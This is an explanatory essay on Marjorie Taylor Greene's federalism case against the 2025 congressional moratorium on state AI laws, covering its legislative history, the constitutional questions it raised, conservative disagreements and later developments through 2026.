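# Marjorie Taylor Greene's states' rights case against a federal ban on state AI laws

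## What was the ban on state AI laws, and how did Greene come to oppose it?

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, represented northwest Georgia in the US House of Representatives from January 2021 to January 2026. For most of those years she was one of President Donald Trump's most vocal allies, but in June 2025 she threatened to vote against his main tax and spending bill because of a clause on artificial intelligence (AI).

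Her objection was about federalism, the division of governing power between the national government and the fifty states. States write most everyday law, including law on crime, contracts, insurance and consumer protection, and on many subjects both levels can legislate. Where the two conflict, valid federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress usually preempts by writing its own rules, which may replace state rules altogether or may set a minimum and allow stricter state laws (floor preemption). The 2025 clause was unusual because it would have blocked most state AI laws without putting any federal AI rules in their place. Greene called that a violation of states' rights, a political term for powers that supporters say belong to the states and should be left to them.

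The clause, known as the moratorium, was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Republicans were moving through a procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of such bills. As the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains, any senator may object to a provision, the chamber's parliamentarian advises on whether it breaks the rule, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. Because a ban on state AI laws does not look much like a budget item, the rule shaped the clause from the start.

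Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold back from new AI rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025 and cited the internet tax moratorium of 1998 as a model. Cruz described that as a ten-year ban, but the 1998 law originally ran for three years and Congress then kept extending it. On 11 May Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the AI moratorium into his committee's part of the budget bill.

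### The House text

Section 43201 begins with $500 million for the Commerce Department to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Hendrix reports that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought this could support a defence of the ban under the Byrd Rule. The argument would be that the ban was part of the spending, because the federal government could not modernise its own systems efficiently if differing state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI.

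The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed banned states and their political subdivisions from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

"Political subdivision" includes counties and cities, so the ban would have covered local ordinances as well as state statutes. The clause uses the verb "enforce", which its definitions do not explain. A legislature could still have passed an AI law, but no state agency or attorney general could have applied it until the ten years were up. Greene said the clause took away the right to "make laws or regulate", which slightly overstates the text but is about right as a description of its effect. It is less clear whether a private person could still have sued under a state AI law, because a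 court would have had to decide whether hearing the suit counted as enforcement by the state.

The ban also covered state laws already on the books. Thierer defended a moratorium on new state enactments, but the House text covers "any law or regulation". It would clearly have blocked Colorado's 2024 act against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, and California's requirement, due to start in 2026, that companies disclose information about their training data. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) describes both. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that 28 states and the Virgin Islands adopted or enacted at least 75 AI measures in the first months of 2025.

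The definitions are broad. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that works "in whole or in part" by AI. An automated decision system is any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Because the second definition includes statistical modelling, which is much older than the chatbots that prompted the debate, it could cover a simple formula for scoring loan applicants. The phrase about interstate commerce narrows the ban only a little, since companies sell most commercial software across state lines.

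The ban had two exceptions. The first protected state laws that promoted AI, if they met three conditions. The law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or speeding its adoption by streamlining procedures such as permits, zoning and procurement. The law could not place any substantive requirement on AI systems (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation and so on) unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems. The second exception let states keep enforcing any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty".

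House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that states would keep their criminal laws and their "laws of general applicability", and so were not losing their rights (Caldwell, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025). Johnson was plainly right about criminal law, but the drafting on general laws is poor. The word "and" joins the three tests, so a law must pass all three, and an ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first because its main purpose is hardly to promote AI. Its defenders would have had to argue that it does not "regulate" AI and so falls outside the ban. That is a reasonable argument, but the courts would have had to decide whether to accept it.

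### From a yes vote to a threat

House members had no chance to vote on the moratorium by itself. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that the chamber took up the rules for debating the bill shortly before midnight on 21 May and adopted them at about half past two in the morning, by 217 to 212, with Greene in favour. The rules were closed, so members could not offer their own amendments from the floor. Later that morning, on 22 May, the House passed the bill by 215 to 214, with Greene in favour and one member voting "present". The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) records all 215 yes votes as Republican.

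Twelve days later, on 3 June, she wrote on X that she had not known about "this section on pages 278-279". The exception for criminal laws is on the next page, 280. In the post, printed in full in *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision* (Nitzberg, 2025), she wrote, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," and promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause intact. On 4 June she told Caldwell that she would "have no part of destroying state rights". At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 5 June, she repeated the pledge and explained her first vote: "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security" (MeriTalk).

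Greene was not the only Republican who voted for the bill without knowing everything in it. *After Muscling Their Bill Through House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* reports that Mike Flood of Nebraska told a town hall he had not known about a provision limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt. But Greene drew more scorn. Three House Democrats, Eric Swalwell, Ted Lieu and Mark Pocan, bluntly told her to read bills before voting on them. She told Nitzberg that she should have "been able to trust Republicans" not to damage federalism, and that the clause mattered more than her having missed it.

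She also hit back in a post quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025): "NONE of them said a single word about this clause until I went public." This is false if "them" means Congress or the bill's opponents generally. When the House Energy and Commerce Committee debated the text on 13 and 14 May, Doris Matsui of California called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers", and Kathy Castor of Florida read out letters against it from civil society groups, as Hendrix reports. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike it, which failed by 24 votes to 29, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

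Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, also wrote to Congress against the moratorium on 16 May, six days before the House vote. MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill* reports that the arguments at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May, the day before the bill passed, centred on the clause. Greene's own account doesn't help her either. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away* reports that she told reporters she "saw people sharing it on X", so other people were already talking about it.

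A more charitable reading is that "them" meant only the colleagues who were mocking her. Swalwell, Lieu and Pocan did not sit on Energy and Commerce, so the committee's record can't be used to tell whether they had mentioned the clause before 3 June. On this reading, the post would be a fair jab at the three of them, but Greene still would not be the one who raised the alarm. She did, however, bring it to people who don't follow committee markups.

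### How the Senate dropped it

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access. A state that wanted the money would have to leave its AI laws unenforced, whereas the House version forbade states to enforce them at all. This condition gave the clause a clearer connection to the federal budget than the House version had.

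People also disagreed about how much money was at stake. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom 'Big, Beautiful Bill'?* (2025), Wesley Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Caldwell that the bill added about $500 million in new BEAD funds and that a state accepting any of it would come under the ten-year pause. If that state then regulated AI anyway, he said, the Commerce Department could take back its earlier BEAD grants as well as the new money. Hodges expected rural, Republican-leaning states to suffer most.

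The parliamentarian allowed the broadband version on the weekend of 21 June, though Greene had hoped for the opposite ruling. Greene then called the clause a "poison pill" and said whoever had "snuck it in" would be to blame if the bill failed, Caldwell reported in *'Big, Beautiful Bill' Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement* (2025).

At the end of June, Cruz tried to save the moratorium by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitation. Their compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws against identity theft and those protecting children, artists and workers. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, called the exemptions "meaningless" because a catch-all clause denied them to any law that placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew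 her support within about a day and offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 before dawn on 1 July. Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

Greene celebrated the same day in a statement carried by Newsmax's *Rep. Greene* (2025). She said she had told the White House that she could not support the bill with the moratorium in it, called the ban "a gift to Big Tech", thanked Blackburn and declared a "huge win for federalism". The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. On 3 July the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214 (Voteview, *119th Congress > House > Vote 189*, 2025). Greene voted yes, as her pledge allowed, and Trump signed the bill the next day.

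The case for Greene's influence rests on timing and the House's narrow vote. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* (Caldwell, 2025) reported on 6 June that senators were looking harder at the clause since she had spoken out. The bill had also passed by one vote, which gave any Republican holdout some power. That margin slightly overstates the threat, because two Republicans had missed the May vote, and Johnson joked that the real score was 217 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'*. On the July count, Greene's defection alone would have left the bill ahead by 217 to 215. If one more Republican had joined her, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

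She may not have had that second vote. Chip Roy of Texas had criticised the clause, but only indirectly. Andy Harris of Maryland, who chairs the hardline House Freedom Caucus, told Caldwell in late June that it was "not going to be a deal-breaker for anyone". Johnson would not change the text for her, and Cruz told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that he was not too worried about her opposition.

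The moratorium had bigger opponents than Greene. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had attacked it on federalism grounds in May, before Greene knew that it existed. A bipartisan group of 260 state lawmakers wrote against it on the day of her post, and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Insurance Journal's account of the 99–1 vote credits the state lawmakers and attorneys general and does not mention Greene. Blackburn's reversal killed the clause, and she had reasons for it that predated Greene's threat. Greene is the only source for what she told the White House and whether anyone there passed it on to the Senate as a warning. She probably made an existing revolt louder and harder for Republicans to dismiss as a Democratic cause, but did not decide its outcome.

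In November 2025, after a public falling-out with Trump, Greene announced that she would resign. She left Congress on 5 January 2026.

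## Does the Constitution give states the right Greene claimed, and do conservatives agree?

Greene made her fullest case on 4 June 2025, the day after her post on X. In a five-minute speech on the House floor, which appears in the Congressional Record under the heading "Protecting Federalism", she argued roughly as follows:

1. Federalism is the foundation of the country, so federal power must always be limited and state power protected.
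2. Federalism lets states make laws to protect their people and regulate the businesses that operate inside their borders.
3. The moratorium would take that power over AI away from the states for ten years.
4. The AI industry's interests cannot justify this, and the industry does not need it. American companies can compete with China while the states compete with each other to attract them.
5. Congress should therefore take the moratorium out of the bill.

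Greene also warned that nobody knows what the AI industry will become, but her states' rights case does not depend on that argument about risk.

The word "always" makes Greene's argument too broad. Every federal law that overrides state law takes some power from the states, so the argument as she stated it would count against many ordinary statutes as well as the moratorium. She also said that people planning for the future "cannot take away States' rights to regulate", which could mean that the Constitution forbids it or only that it would be wrong. Greene cited no clause or court case, so it is hard to tell which she meant.

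Greene was clearer at the House Oversight hearing the next day. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she was chairing when her turn came to ask questions. She read the moratorium aloud, called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and asked each of the five witnesses whether they supported federalism, yes or no.

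Yll Bajraktari, president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, said he could not answer because of his background, and Greene took that as a no. Bhavin Shah, who founded the software company Moveworks, supported states' rights but wanted it to be easier for young companies to deal with fifty states. He said yes when Greene pressed him. Linda Miller of TrackLight, a fraud-detection company, said yes. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed a pause on new AI rules, also said yes, but he called federalism "a two-sided coin" of states' rights and interstate commerce. "The Constitution is clear on federalism," Greene replied. "It is one side, state rights or none." The last witness, Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School, called the moratorium "nutty" and said he supported federalism "in general", which Greene complained was vague.

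Four of the five said yes, including Thierer and Schneier, who disagreed completely about preemption. Her question could not separate supporters of preemption from opponents, because hardly anyone in American politics claims to oppose federalism.

### What the Constitution leaves to the states

Thierer's view of the law was more accurate than Greene's. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. But the Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and the Supremacy Clause is the basis for federal preemption of state law. States do have a right to regulate, but Congress can override it on any subject within its powers. Greene's "one side" is nearer to the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced. Under the Articles, Congress mostly had to act through the states and could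 not govern people directly.

Where Congress has not legislated, states have a lot of room to act under their police powers, which the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, describes as powers to look after residents' health, safety and welfare. The most useful recent case for Greene is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from animals kept in inhumane conditions, even if the farm was in another state. Pork producers objected that the law imposed heavy new costs on people outside California, and that these costs outweighed any benefit to Californians. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* recounts that the Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch’s Ruling Against the Pork Industry Contained a Telling Confession* quotes Justice Gorsuch's refusal to create new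 limits on states' power "to regulate goods sold within their borders".

By the same reasoning, a state can regulate AI products sold to its residents even if a company elsewhere has to change what it makes. Courts may strike down a state law that discriminates against outsiders or burdens interstate trade far more than it helps locals, but that is usually hard to prove.

But *Ross* helps Greene only until Congress legislates. Gorsuch's opinion left Congress free to override California's pork law, and Congress could do the same to state AI laws. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* defends the moratorium on this ground. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, replies that AI is not always interstate. Her example is Tennessee regulating an educational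 product that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Congress could probably override even that regulation under current law, because the Supreme Court lets Congress regulate local economic activity if, taken together, it substantially affects the national market. For the same reason, Congress almost certainly has power over most commercial AI.

### An order to the states, or a right for companies?

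Greene could have made a better constitutional argument from the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may not order states to pass, keep or repeal laws. In the leading case, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal offence. The justices saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to act and ordering it not to.

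Ordinary preemption avoids this problem because Congress makes a rule for private people or companies, and state law gives way where it conflicts. For instance, federal law bars generic drug makers from changing the approved label, so a state can't require them to add a warning. Under *Murphy*, a preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and be best read as a rule for private actors. The moratorium meets the first requirement for most commercial AI, but the second is a problem because the clause put no duties on AI companies and instructed only the states. Goodman argues that it was not preemption at all and would probably fail.

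Riggs makes the best case on the other side in *Moratoria After Murphy*. He starts with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress told states not to "enact or enforce" laws on airlines' rates, routes or services. This also sounds like an order to states, but in *Murphy* the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal limits. Riggs argues that the moratorium would likewise have given people and companies a right to be free of state AI laws. He finds no case that requires Congress to add its own regulations, and points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a regulatory scheme. And if a clause does command states, adding rules for companies would not make it constitutional.

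Riggs is persuasive about most of what the House passed. The betting law stopped states from lifting restrictions, which gave gamblers no new federal freedom, whereas the moratorium would have lifted restrictions on companies. MeriTalk reported that Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, also pointed out at the 5 June hearing that legislatures could still pass AI laws. But he went too far when he described the clause as a request to the states, because it was a ban.

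Riggs's argument is weaker when a state is governing only itself. Goodman mentions a Texas bill to make state agencies tell people when they are dealing with AI. No private company needs protection from such a law, so a federal ban on enforcing it looks much more like an order to Texas. Had the moratorium become law, a court might have upheld it for private companies but refused to apply it to a state's own offices.

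The Court's reasons for the anti-commandeering rule help Greene more than the rule itself does on the question of whether Congress should impose the moratorium. One reason is that voters need to know whom to blame. Under the moratorium, a Georgian harmed by an AI hiring tool might have complained to state officials who could do nothing because of Congress's decision. Another reason is that dividing power between the federal and state governments protects individuals from abuse by either.

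Some objections to broad preemption don't depend on Greene's claim that the Constitution supports only the states' side. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea, even though Congress has the power to do it. Marsha Blackburn's objection was also about what Congress should do. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, she said states had to stay free to protect their citizens until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the lack of a federal replacement confused the whole debate, and concludes that universal preemption is probably unnecessary for now.

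### Withholding money from states that regulate

After the moratorium's defeat, Greene applied the same argument to federal funding. On 24 July 2025 she posted that Trump's new executive order on AI threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI, which she called "an absolute threat to federalism" (Baio, *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan*).

Greene attributed the threat to the wrong document. Willson (2025), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts*, says the order was about speeding up permits for data centres. The threat was in the AI Action Plan, a policy paper the White House released on 23 July, the day Trump signed the order. Baio's article repeats the mistake.

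The threat to states' funding was real but narrower than Greene made it sound. The passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* concerns only AI-related funding. The White House urged agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much.

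Congress can often pay states to do what it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress hold back a share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* (2006) describes the decision as a seemingly easy way around the limits on regulating states directly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) describes limits on this power too. States must have clear notice of a condition, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money. It must not coerce states or push them into violating another part of the Constitution. The requirement that a condition relate to the money's purpose is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for failing it.

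Coercion is the limit closest to Greene's complaint. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court considered how Congress could treat states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes. Congress could have denied them the new money for the expansion, but it had also threatened their existing Medicaid funds, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "a gun to the head". The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) notes that the funds at stake made up about 10% of an average state's budget, and that few other federal programs are close to that size. Grants for AI projects are much smaller, so a state would struggle to prove coercion. The Senate's broadband version of the moratorium was more open to a coercion challenge where it reached grants that states had already won, but those were also far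 smaller than Medicaid.

A state would do better to argue that the condition was too vague. Officials reading the Action Plan could not tell a "burdensome" AI law from a "prudent" one. Between 2022 and 2024, three federal appeals courts rejected a condition in a pandemic relief law because Congress had not made clear which state tax cuts would violate it.

States could also argue that the president had no authority to set the condition. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add conditions only as far as Congress has allowed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) predicted that the lawsuits would depend partly on which funds the administration tried to withhold. But a win on this ground would mainly protect Congress's power against the president's. Greene's post is fair as a political complaint about pressure on states,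 but under *Dole* much of that pressure is lawful.

### Two conservative traditions

Greene told Fox News that Republicans are focused on reducing federal power and protecting state rights. Many are, but conservatives have also long wanted a national free market in which companies don't have to follow different rules in each state. They had to choose between these goals when deciding whether to support the moratorium on state AI laws.

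Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, sided with the states because he doubted that Congress could write good AI laws. Rand Paul of Kentucky did not like Washington "telling states they can or cannot do anything", but he expected opponents of the clause to have to accept it. Both spoke to the Washington Examiner for *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*. Josh Hawley went further, calling the moratorium "constitutional kryptonite", according to the National Law Review. Some Republican governors also opposed the clause.

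When Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, doubted that the administration had the power to stop states from regulating AI, according to LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). His objection was narrower than Greene's because it left open whether Congress had that power. Blackburn's was narrower too, since she opposed blocking state laws before federal ones were ready, not preemption itself. Of these Republicans, Paul came closest to Greene's absolute position.

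The state legislators who wrote to Congress on 3 June called states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, and argued that the moratorium would freeze policy just when experiments were most needed. Their case for state power is better than Greene's in one respect, because it gives a reason to want states to set different policies on AI in particular. But it also depends on results, so it would weaken if the experiments went badly or if one state's experiment spread to all the others.

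Supporters of a national market worry about that last possibility. In his written testimony for the 5 June hearing, *The Federal Government In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Thierer credits America's lead in computing to the light national rules that Congress and the Clinton administration adopted for the internet in the 1990s. He writes that entrepreneurs did not have to face fifty "State Computer Commissions". He wants Congress to protect the interstate marketplace with "some degree of preemption", which is milder than the House text. Higgins argued that AI is inherently interstate commerce. Ted Cruz presented the moratorium as part of the voters' mandate to unleash economic growth. Mike Flood of Nebraska compared AI to privacy, where he said even state-regulated insurance companies were asking for a federal standard.

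The market side also has a self-government argument, which Greene did not answer. After *Ross*, a state as large as California can set terms for products made all over the country. If an AI company builds one product to satisfy California, people in Georgia may live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. Greene could fairly reply that Georgia could still write its own rules without the moratorium, but could not enforce them under it. Even so, her idea of each state looking after its own people suits a factory or a hospital better than software sold nationwide.

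Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that by November 2026 the National Governors Association, which includes both parties, had settled on federal rules for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children. That keeps much of what Greene wanted, but it also gives the federal government a role in regulating AI.

### Greene's own national ban

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again looking for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws. Greene answered on X that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state" (quoted by LexisNexis).

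"Anything else" is hard to reconcile with Greene's own bills. Fox News reported that she was pushing one to punish people who perform gender-transition procedures on minors. That bill, the Protect Children's Innocence Act, would make such care a federal crime, even in states that allow it. Regulating medicine is one of the states' oldest responsibilities, so on a strict view of states' rights, her bill intrudes more obviously than a law about software would.

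Her best reply uses the distinction from *Murphy*. The bill on transition care would regulate private people, with Congress deciding the question itself and voters able to hold its members responsible. The moratorium would have stopped the states from deciding while Congress decided almost nothing itself. A person can consistently accept national rules on subjects that Congress is ready to settle and object when it blocks state laws on a subject it has left open.

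To use this reply, though, Greene would have to drop the words "always", "anything else" and "one side". She also could no longer object on states' rights grounds to a federal law that replaced state AI rules with real federal ones, and would have to argue against it on its merits.

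## Why did Greene think ten years was too long to tie states' hands?

Greene also argued, in a post of 3 June 2025 quoted by FOX 10 Phoenix, that people have "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years and that "tying states' hands is potentially dangerous".

Greene argued that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in one, five or ten years, and that some of it may be harmful. A ban fixed now would be dangerous because it would take away one means of response, state law, before anyone knew what the harms were. She needed to assume only that AI might turn out badly and that state laws would help if it did.

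Greene's argument that no one knows how AI will develop counts much more heavily against a long ban than a short one, because people can see one year ahead better than ten. Her states' rights argument doesn't depend on the ban's length, since if taking power from the states is wrong in principle, a one-year ban is wrong too.

At the hearing on 5 June, Greene asked all five witnesses whether they could predict the future of AI in one, five or ten years. None said yes, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Yll Bajraktari thought nobody could, and Greene cut him off when he began to explain. Bhavin Shah said that five years was hard to predict, then answered no when she insisted on a yes or no. Bruce Schneier said "Not a chance," and Linda Miller and Adam Thierer also said no.

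Thierer's answer is the most telling because he wanted governments to hold back from new AI rules. Both sides accepted that the future was uncertain but disagreed about how to respond. Greene's question was also too broad, since it asked about one year and ten years together. People who can't predict AI exactly may still have a good idea of its direction.

### The harms she named

Greene talked most about jobs. She wrote that AI would replace work "from media to manufacturing to even construction", and that her manufacturing district, where she put unemployment at 2.8%, could end up with one of the highest rates in the country. At the hearing she said people would "go hungry" if Georgia could not make laws to protect their jobs. MeriTalk reports that the 260 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress that week also listed job loss among their concerns, along with deepfake scams and discrimination.

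She also told Caldwell that AI's own creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". This fairly describes what several of them have said. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Her other fears are harder to test. She called herself "pro humanity" and "not pro transhumanity". Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Greene did not name a product she feared or a state law that would stop it. She also warned that governments would seize private land to connect "the future Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, though the moratorium gave nobody a new power to take land.

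If nobody can predict AI one year ahead, as Greene claims, she can't be sure that it "will replace jobs." But she could make the same argument by saying only that there is a serious chance of heavy job losses.

### An invented example

Suppose that each year, independent of other years, there is a 10% chance that AI causes a new kind of harm that only a new law can deal with. The 10% is an invented number. The chance of no such harm in ten years is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one is about 65%. Over three years, the length of a later federal proposal, that chance falls to about 27%.

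The gap is wider when measured by how long states would have to wait to respond to a harm. If a harm appears in the second year of a ten-year ban, states cannot respond for eight more years. Averaged over every case, including those where no harm appears, the wait is about 3.5 years under the ten-year ban and 0.3 years under the three-year one. That makes the average wait about twelve times as long under a ban that lasts about three times as long.

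These figures leave out Congress, which could deal with the harm itself or repeal the ban. If Congress promptly dealt with half of all such harms, the yearly chance of an unanswered one would fall to 5%, and the ten-year chance to about 40%. But Congress would have to pass a law to do either, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, and the ban would continue if Congress did nothing.

Mike Johnson suggested that a bill setting federal AI rules would follow. Greene told Caldwell that she had not read that bill and would not "destroy federalism" on a promise. Her caution looks sensible in hindsight. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the most Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs.

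The example also leaves out the moratorium's exception for criminal laws, which would have let a legislature make a newly discovered misuse of AI a crime. The 10% should therefore cover only harms that call for other kinds of law. For instance, a state might want regular audits of AI hiring tools, which are hard to achieve by prosecuting people.

### If nobody knows, why let states legislate?

Greene's argument has a weak point, because uncertainty about AI's future is also a reason to wait, as Thierer wanted. If legislators don't know what AI will be like in 2030, they are likely to write bad laws for it in 2025. Those laws may burden harmless products and miss the harm that arrives.

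Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, reported on the conservative site Townhall that governors wanted a say in regulating AI despite their limited understanding of it. The same complaint could be made about Congress. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, joked at the June hearing that some of his colleagues "cannot hardly spell" AI and were now going to regulate it.

Greene could answer that states don't have to legislate early. They could wait until a harm appears and then act, but a ban would make them keep waiting. This is a good answer in theory, but many legislatures were not waiting for harms to appear before legislating.

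So her argument works only if bad state laws are easier to undo than a bad federal ban, and they probably are. A state can amend its law on its own, as Colorado did when it rewrote its AI act, and other states can learn from the mistake. A federal ban covers all fifty states and prevents them from trying the laws that might show whether the ban was a mistake.

However, repealing a bad state law does not undo all the harm it did. Thierer told the hearing that 608,000 people had died of cancer in the previous year and that AI could now help. If a badly written law keeps a good diagnostic tool away from patients for two years, repeal comes too late for some of them. Lifting the moratorium after mass layoffs would not have undone all the harm either. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) notes that losing a job to new technology hurts workers well beyond the initial shock.

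Both kinds of mistake can therefore do people permanent harm. A federal mistake would affect more people and take longer to correct, which is a good reason to oppose a ten-year ban but a weaker reason to oppose a short one that Congress would have to renew.

### Could states have prevented these harms?

Georgia could have taxed AI systems that replace workers or limited their use in factories, and the moratorium would probably have blocked both. But Georgia can't stop a factory in Ohio or China from automating and selling the same goods for less, so it might save some jobs at a local plant for a while and later lose the whole plant.

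Greene told Caldwell that governors would want AI jobs and so would "have very few laws or regulations". She meant this as reassurance that states would not overregulate the industry, but a state competing to attract AI companies is also less likely to restrict them to protect factory workers.

State laws meant to help workers can also speed up automation. Fortune (2026) describes research finding that minimum wage increases led manufacturers to adopt more robots, though the research did not measure whether the displaced workers found new jobs.

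ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants governments to concentrate on retraining people for growing industries. Georgia could have paid for retraining and more generous unemployment benefits under the moratorium, because neither regulates AI. The benefits would not save a particular job, but they would help with the hunger and lost paychecks Greene described.

States would also struggle to prevent the worst harm she mentioned. A large state could require safety tests from companies that want to sell there, which might change how they build their models, but it could do much less about a dangerous system run from abroad. Greene's argument from ignorance is strongest for irreversible disasters, which are also the harms a single state is least able to stop.

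### What happened by the end of 2026

The clearest surprise was in hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to help them secure their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

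It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had probably risen sharply too. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

This supports Greene's point that AI can become dangerous sooner than people expect. It also shows that "no idea" is an exaggeration, because the trend was already rising and the error was a matter of months. Mythos Preview is weaker support for her claim that states need to be free to respond. Anthropic itself restricted the model, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk, and national security is mainly a federal responsibility.

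Greene's forecast about jobs had not come true nationally by late 2026. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The rate fell partly because fewer people were working or looking for work. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs that month. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) attributes this gain partly to investment in AI.

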